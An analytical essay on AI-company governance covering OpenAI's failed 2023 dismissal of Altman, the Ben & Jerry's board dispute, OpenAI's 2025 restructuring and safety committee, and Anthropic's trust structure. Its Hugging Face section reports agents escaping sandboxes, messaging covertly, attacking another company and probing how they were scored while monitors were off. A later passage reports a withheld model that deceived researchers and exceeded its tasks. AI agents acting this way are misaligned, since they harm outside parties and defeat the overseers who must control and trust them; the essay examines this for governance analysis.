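If the directors had refused to back down and the staff had left, the board would have kept control of a nearly empty company, and the researchers would have worked for Microsoft, which had no board charged with protecting such a mission. Even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to give in, unless she thought that breaking up OpenAI would slow AI development considerably. The nonprofit's power was much less useful once the staff could move together to a company it didn't control.

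It is harder to say how much of this was about money. Sutskever had about $4 billion of vested shares, but he testified that he wasn't concerned about losing his equity and that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs, or annoyance at a decision nobody had explained to them. In the letter, employees complained about the process. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board never tested their threat to leave.

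The board's legal power did win it some concessions. Altman initially returned without his board seat, one of the directors who fired him stayed, and an outside firm investigated. An adviser with no power to fire him would probably have won none of these.

### The board's mistakes

Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence for the second explanation, that the board acted badly. He said the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had relied heavily on Murati for his information and hadn't checked it with several of the people his memo named. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal, which was a serious misjudgment.

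The board's choice of Murati as interim chief executive went wrong almost immediately. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." Toner blamed her for not defending the decision, and said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realizing that "she was the wind." The directors should have found out whether Murati would support them before putting her in charge.

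The board had reasons to act quickly and secretly. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, a slower inquiry might never have reached a vote. McCauley testified that she heard reports that Altman and Brockman had phoned employees after the dismissal to tell them about "an evil coup." Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

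Still, the board no longer needed secrecy once it had fired Altman. It could then have told employees about ChatGPT, the DSB and the memo, perhaps without naming its sources. Instead, it gave them one vague sentence to justify a decision that threatened their jobs and savings. A better explanation might not have changed many minds, given the money at stake. But because the board explained so little, we can't tell how much of the revolt was about money, so we can't conclude from this case that a competent board would also have lost.

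### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much. Most critics have the opposite worry, that investors, founders and employees with shares will wear guardians down until they do too little, and Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen too. A company can reward managers for raising profits because it can measure profits, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity. If investors can't remove guardians either, little disciplines the guardians' judgment. They may then take a drastic step that hurts investors and also sets back the mission, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

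At OpenAI, they argue, the directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes and got the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, and most of the directors who had tried to remove him left. Sutskever and Murati later started rival companies without mission guardians. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that "it seems like overall safety has been harmed."

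Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with investors' interests could override those investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They excluded Patagonia and Mozilla because neither has outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the charitable bodies that control them want them to make money. Anthropic differs from the other two because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end its trust.

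### The ice cream boycott

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999, its stock had fallen by almost half from its peak, and the consumer goods company Unilever bought it the next year. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual eleven-seat board. Unilever filled two of the seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their group.

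The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The arrangement lasted two decades without an open fight, though the directors sometimes considered suing. According to the directors, their objections persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory that its chief executive had proposed closing in 2008.

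In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors, led by their chair Anuradha Mittal, decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The company announced that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company from refusing to sell in some areas under Israel's control while selling in others, so leaving the territories meant leaving Israel. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The directors publicly objected that they had never agreed to this.

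At least six American states sold or said they would sell their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and the licensee sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by giving him the permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever over this. In the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or help the farmers in some other way. The directors sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever hadn't kept its promises.

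Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which it spun off in 2025. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble because Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and the licensee ended up with stronger rights than before. But Unilever also published disappointing financial results around the time of the boycott, so the boycott can't explain the whole fall in its stock. Its chief executive announced his departure in 2022, after both the boycott and a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

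The licensee had been selling the ice cream since the 1980s and would probably have continued if the directors had done nothing. The directors failed to stop the sales and made them harder to stop later, but they also won promises of money for causes they supported. This result isn't obviously much worse for the mission than if they hadn't tried. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott went beyond the company's historical mission, which centered on things like sustainability and philanthropy. If they are right, the episode shows that guardians can stray from a mission, which is a different problem from damaging it.

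Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. This is a reason to look closely at how he and Reiter interpret the history, though it doesn't make the history wrong.

### Did OpenAI become less safe?

There is some evidence that the change of directors after Altman's return affected OpenAI's safety decisions. Campbell, who worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, testified that the new directors didn't have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. OpenAI later broke up her team and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Campbell doubted that OpenAI could achieve its mission without that work.

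But the departures are weaker evidence than Fried and Reiter suggest. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, said her complaints about Altman concerned management, and she had helped bring him back. Either might have left even if the board had never dismissed Altman. OpenAI may also have broken up its safety teams because of commercial pressure that had nothing to do with the dismissal.

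Whether the board made OpenAI less safe depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Altman would still have been chief executive, so his return doesn't count as a loss. The directors' seats weren't secure either, so they may have been about to lose the influence they gave up. In October 2023, Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. Sutskever supported the idea at one point.

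The most convincing harm is that the failed dismissal exposed how weak the board was. Before November 2023, Altman had to consider that the directors might remove him. Afterward, everyone knew the staff could bring him back, so removal was less of a threat. But OpenAI later strengthened its formal safety oversight in at least one respect by giving a board committee clear authority to halt a release.

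On this evidence, dismissing Altman probably made OpenAI's board less able to restrain him, at least for a while. It is much harder to tell whether the dismissal made OpenAI's models more dangerous.

### Can two cases carry the claim?

Two crises are too few to estimate how often guardians cause them. If the true chance were one in four, both companies would still have a crisis one time in sixteen. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for about 21 years before the boycott, and OpenAI combined guardians with investors for more than four years before it fired Altman. Together that is two crises in roughly 25 years, which sounds less alarming than two crises in two companies.

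The choice of companies may also have made the pattern look stronger. Fried and Reiter include only companies whose missions sharply conflicted with investors' interests from the start. At Ben & Jerry's, a sharp conflict is much easier to see after 2021 than it was in 2000. The company's priorities in 2000 included sustainable farming, charity and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, which seemed to pose little threat to Unilever.

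Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the chief executive and could transfer the business. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman but couldn't keep the staff. In both cases, the guardians could start a conflict but lacked the power to win it, so the shared problem may not be that they had too much power. This fits the first explanation at least as well as the third, since stronger guardians might have achieved what they wanted, for better or worse.

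It is easier to accept Fried and Reiter's narrower claim that guardians can misjudge their own strength, and that a failed intervention can leave them worse off than waiting would have. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI will have another such crisis soon, partly because the company presumably chose new directors it expected to behave differently. The directors also know that engineers can take an abandoned project elsewhere.

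Fried and Reiter suggest protecting investors with a rule like Anthropic's, which lets stockholders remove the guardians. Such a rule would discourage justified interventions as well as reckless ones. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this tradeoff and say they don't know whether society is better off if investors can't remove OpenAI's guardians.

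## Has safety oversight at OpenAI held since investors gained a larger role?

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, almost two years after its board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. He ran the company both before and after the restructuring, so the two periods can be roughly compared. OpenAI's safety overseers kept almost all of their formal powers. It is much less certain that they have made the company safer. They have formally requested at least two delays, but they also had authority over safety in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company.

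### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing it in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. A year later they let a revised plan go ahead in return for commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

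The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake fell to about 22% in March 2026 if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised that month. A smaller stake wouldn't weaken the Foundation's control, which depends on a special class of stock called Class N that lets it appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with a narrow exception for acquisitions, create other shares that can vote for directors.

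The Foundation's control over who serves as a director has two gaps. The California agreement calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, so stockholders may be able to remove them too. The Foundation's board could also give up its Class N stock, although it would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to lose its right to appoint directors.

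Investors gained a larger claim on profits and a route to a public share offering, but not the right to choose directors. Microsoft, the best-known investor, gave up some of its power over OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 at the latest but is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft still has plenty of influence as a supplier.

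| | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped |
| Who controls the for-profit company | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, through Class N stock |
| What directors must consider on safety | The mission | The mission |
| What directors must consider on other matters | The mission | The mission, stockholders and others the company affects |
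| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Could halt a release from September 2024 | Can still halt a release, and OpenAI has promised California that it will keep this power |

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had opposed any restructuring, called the final plan a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first one. Compared with OpenAI's previous structure, the new structure protects the mission less well in ordinary business decisions and about as well in safety decisions.

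### The duty to ignore investors

Under the California agreement, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" when deciding safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires, and it means a director can't justify a quick release as a legal duty to investors.

But OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. Suppose the company has to decide whether to lend a team of testers 5% of its computers for two months. The directors can consider the revenue those computers would otherwise earn if this is a budget decision, but not if it is a safety decision. Most hard choices about safety cost money, so a company could avoid much of the duty by classifying them as business decisions.

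The extent of the SSC's authority is also uncertain. That authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, thirteen months before the restructuring. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The agreement also promised the committee a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. This could mean that a release has to wait for the committee's approval, which sounds stronger than the power to object described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee must approve releases or can only object to them.

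California's attorney general can enforce the state's agreement with OpenAI in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general before making any material change to the safety committee's authority. The restructuring gave the committee little new power, but it made it harder for management to quietly take away the power the committee already had.

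### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's board is supposed to oversee the company's board, and nine of its eleven directors sit on both. The other two have no vote on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

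OpenAI had promised to name a second Foundation-only director within a year of its restructuring, and Christiano joined the board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before that deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move, since it came after the Hugging Face incident. Public relations may explain the timing, but he would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted reassuring publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of humanity catastrophically losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI," wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

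He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." It is sensible to judge OpenAI's committee the same way.

The other nine directors on the Foundation's board could outvote Christiano and Kolter, but the two are closer to a majority on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI had named four SSC members before the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If all four have stayed, Christiano is the fifth member, and he and Kolter would need one more vote for a majority.

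Many of the other directors have business interests connected to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to the company or its market, out of the ten in office before Christiano arrived. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run banks that are OpenAI customers. A customer may want a good relationship with Altman even if he doesn't want a rushed model. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

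One advantage of the overlap is that directors who also sit on the company's board should hear more about what management is doing. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they couldn't find this out. Kolter can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive everything its directors receive.

The committee may not have time to investigate the problems it hears about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that anyone worked full-time to support its oversight. The Foundation also had no chief executive then. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May, Taylor, the Foundation's chair, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's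 oversight role, but it was still a strange way to describe a body that can halt any release.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

The best public evidence is Kolter's testimony at the same trial. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." Lopatto and Field (2026) reported the same statement in their live coverage of the trial for The Verge. Kolter added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

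This evidence suggests that the committee does not exist only on paper. In October 2025, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal was at least an attempt to do so, and Kolter's testimony makes Weissman's claim harder to defend.

But Kolter didn't identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the reasons. When he testified, the committee had held its formal powers for about twenty months, thirteen of them before the restructuring. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the committee became more or less active once investors had a larger stake.

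OpenAI might also have delayed its models without the committee. If the safety staff had already told Altman that a model needed another two weeks, a formal request from the committee changed nothing. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays that management doesn't mind. A dispute over a delay that cost OpenAI a lot of money would show which is true, but no such dispute is public.

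There is also no public case of the committee refusing a release. This is weak evidence that the committee lacks power, since OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep a refusal secret, but it means outsiders have to take the committee's strength largely on trust.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of safety concerns stopping a release. The company had been expected to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. But the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety committee had any part in the decision. Customers wouldn't want an agent like that either, so a company interested only in profit might also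 have withheld it.

Some delays come from outside the company. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 because the government asked it to, according to Lawfare.

### Reports of hurried testing

The best-known complaints about rushed tests come from before the restructuring. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, by its launch date that May. They fit the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

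In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This answer is reasonable up to a point. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which no team of people could do in a week. But some dangers take time and imagination to find. A person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

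OpenAI's investors still had capped profits at the time of both reports, so removing the caps can't have caused the hurry. By the time of the 2025 report, the SSC had the power to delay a release, so it either thought the shorter tests were good enough, didn't know how short they were, or chose not to act.

After the restructuring, the complaints shifted toward OpenAI's rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework drops the Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt development at the Critical level. It also mostly covers models released to outsiders, while the Preparedness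 Framework also covers models used only by employees.

The older framework remains in effect, so OpenAI hasn't abandoned those promises. But California can fine the company for breaking the newer framework, and apparently not for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one. The fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the money.

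### The safety teams

*OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI closed in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, when investors' profits were still capped. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of their research and that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. OpenAI had about 770 employees in total in November 2023. The number of safety staff doesn't seem to have fallen sharply, although their share of the workforce may have.

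In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The reorganization was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organization report to a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Safety staff who work closely with researchers can influence a model while it is still in training, but under this structure they also report to someone whose success depends partly on finishing it.

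OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and called the change streamlining before a share offering. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

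Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior people inside existing teams are responsible for separate dangers. Effective oversight depends on whether anyone below Jain still looks at all of a model's dangers together. If each leader reports that his own area is just about acceptable, the SSC could miss a risk that arises from a combination, such as a model that is good at both hacking and hiding what it does.

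*OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risk right before the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times reports that this happened weeks after the incident, in which case it can't have been the cause. That is still a surprising time to reorganize the team.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began in May 2026, when some agents that OpenAI was training and testing found a way out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. Sandboxes are sealed environments meant to keep agents off the internet and away from one another. From May 12, agents working on unrelated tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed the board that month but didn't understand its significance.

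On June 27, OpenAI's security responders linked suspicious activity to one of the evaluations and advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed the internal server they had been using. OpenAI accidentally erased the message board when it rebuilt the server, and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The agents then found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. Over a weekend, they carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories.

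OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. In August, the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

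OpenAI had monitors that could have caught this, which may be the most damaging detail. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI had stressed how important they were for models inside the company. But it admitted that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." It paused some training and testing, promised tighter isolation and more monitoring, and said the SSC would oversee its investigation. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law and let in its first outside assessors in November. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that "we have unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI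 will slow down*). The pauses partly support that claim, though they came after the break-in had already caused damage.

The SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, gives it the most influence just before a launch, but these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better sandboxes in May or June. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, its legal authority was useless in this case; otherwise, the committee either failed to act or asked for too little.

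A different ownership structure might not have prevented the incident. The publicly known mistakes look like ordinary engineering failures: a team misread a warning, responders underestimated a risk, and nobody switched on a monitor. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, though Not For Private Gain judges OpenAI's case the most serious. There is no public evidence that management cited cost in rejecting a proposal from within OpenAI to stop the evaluations, which would make it easier to blame investors.

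### What the courts have decided

Two lawsuits concern OpenAI's conduct, and neither has settled whether its structure keeps it safe. In the first, Musk demanded $150 billion. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

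The verdict was about a deadline, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to its mission. The judge had also told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony was more useful, because without it the public might never have learned that the SSC had asked for any delays.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without proper safeguards and calls the attack a foreseeable result. OpenAI had several warnings in June and early July, which helps the state's case. But no court has ruled on the allegations, and a warning can easily seem obvious to engineers once they know what followed it.

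The suit gives OpenAI a financial reason to prevent another incident, whoever owns the company. California had relied partly on the Foundation to supervise OpenAI for the previous year, and evidently didn't think that was enough.

### Investors, growth, competition or leadership?

Growth in the capability and number of OpenAI's agents explains the Hugging Face incident better than a change of ownership does. In 2024, the agents couldn't have found unknown security flaws and used them to attack another company, so even reckless owners couldn't have caused this accident. By 2026, the agents were far more capable, and OpenAI was running so many that 1,200 could talk to one another before anyone understood what was happening. The new structure had to control more dangerous models than the old one did, and the same quality of oversight produces worse accidents with such models, so a before-and-after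 comparison is unfair to the new structure.

Competition explains why OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week better than growth does, since a growing company could have chosen a later launch date. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, probably not by coincidence. Competitive pressure was strong before and after the restructuring, which fits a record with problems in both periods. It fits less well with OpenAI's decisions to pause training and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were close behind.

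A change of leadership could explain some of the reorganizations. Altman remained in charge, but most of the directors who had tried to remove him were gone by 2024, and the head of safety systems changed that year and again in 2026. New managers often rearrange teams, so the closures may reflect their preferences more than reduced concern for safety. In October 2026, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, who accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. The board, however, has recently moved toward greater concern for safety, since Christiano worries more about catastrophe than almost any director of a large company.

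The argument that investors weakened safety oversight rests mainly on timing and motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it reorganized its safety staff, and, if the Financial Times is right, it linked the two. But *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI would delay the offering. If investors had pushed OpenAI into recklessness, it probably would not have postponed the offering, paused its training and canceled a model within about two months, although a company facing an investigation might do all three to protect the eventual price of its shares.

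The comparison also lacks an earlier period that was clearly free of investor influence. OpenAI had been planning to restructure since at least the autumn of 2024, and its managers may have started trying to please future investors long before those investors got their shares. So investors may have had some influence on the hurried tests of 2025. On balance, growth and competition explain most of the record, and there is little sign that removing the profit caps made OpenAI's safety decisions worse. A public offering would put more pressure on oversight, because thousands of new stockholders would be watching for delays. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive an offering.

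## Does Anthropic's trust shape what the company does about safety?

OpenAI's overseers have fired a chief executive and formally asked for at least two delays. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has chosen several directors, but there is no public case of it blocking a release or otherwise opposing management. The founders seem to have been behind two cautious decisions, one in 2022 and one in 2026, that are often cited in favor of Anthropic's structure. The trust had no seat on the board at the time of the first.

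So the trust probably hasn't changed much so far. The better argument for it is that it could matter later, if the founders leave or stop caring about safety. But the trust's rules seem to protect it much better against the founders' successors than against the founders themselves.

### How the trust works

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that becoming a public benefit corporation let its directors consider the general public's interests but gave them no incentive to do so. The founders wanted the trust to create that incentive, since directors chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company have less reason to put stockholders first.

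The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets its holder elect and remove a set number of directors. The stock pays nothing and never expires. The number of directors rose in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a plan that began with one director out of five and ended with three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

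Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event. The company said that starting slowly would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design, and that young companies often work best with few people to consult.

The trust has five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to hold one another accountable, but short terms also let a majority remove a troublesome trustee fairly quickly.

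The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so any pay they receive shouldn't depend on the share price. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must warn the trustees before taking certain major actions. These rights are valuable because directors can struggle to get reliable information, as OpenAI's complained in 2023. However, the right to request information is most useful to trustees who already suspect a problem.

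Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-term issues, such as whether the company's leaders have enough incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks. It didn't expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

The trustees would usually have to work through the board to stop a dangerous release. They would need to find out about the danger and persuade their directors to act, or replace them with directors who would. Those directors would then have to overrule Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or fire him. The trust has a more direct say only in special cases, such as releases that Anthropic justifies partly by citing the danger of rivals' models.

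The company can enforce the trust if the trustees neglect their duty, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public can't. A stockholder might well sue trustees for being too cautious, but it is hard to imagine one suing them for being too lenient. OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger in this respect because the state's attorney general can enforce it.

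### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of common stock the company now has.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits? |
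|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, with at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
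| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but control just over half of the general vote. The ownership estimate is based on Lichtenberg's report that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

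The offering shifted power to the founders, mainly from other investors. Before it, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created the investors' seat alongside the trust's share to give investors direct representation "into the future." The trust kept its four seats, but the other three now depend on the general vote, which the founders control.

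This arrangement should protect a cautious board from impatient stockholders. If the directors delay a model and the share price falls by a third, the new stockholders can complain or sell but can't vote the directors out. Giving founders shares with extra votes doesn't in itself show concern for safety, though. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

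Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust still elects its own four directors, but an arrangement meant to make the board more independent of the company has given a senior executive a role she couldn't otherwise have had.

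### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic has always given stockholders a way to change the trust, or end its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in its 2023 announcement. A supermajority of stockholders has to agree, and the required size grows as the trust gains power. Critics complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so nobody outside the company could tell how hard it would be to abolish the trust.

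In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) looked for the override procedure in the company's pre-offering charter but didn't find it. Under that charter, the trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public in early October.

Later that month, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is probably one reason for Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters but no claim on profits.

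If he is right, the people most able to strip the trust of its power are now insiders. Fund managers who bought the stock in November couldn't do it over the founders' objections. But if the trust's directors fired Dario Amodei because he insisted on releasing a dangerous model, employees could side with the founders and vote to take away the trust's power. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to quit to reverse the firing of their CEO.

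The staff's ability to overrule the trustees could be useful if the trustees made a foolish decision, since employees know the models better than almost anyone. It also makes Fried and Reiter's worry about reckless guardians less applicable. But a dispute serious enough to require the trust would probably also involve a lot of money, and employees would be voting with their own savings at stake.

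The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A new majority of general stockholders would need several years to replace all the directors elected by stockholders, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

The trust will probably gain power as the founders leave, but it is much weaker if they stay and change their minds about safety. This won't bother someone who trusts the seven founders indefinitely, but the founders also hold shares that have become worth billions of dollars.

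### The trust's appointments and vacancies

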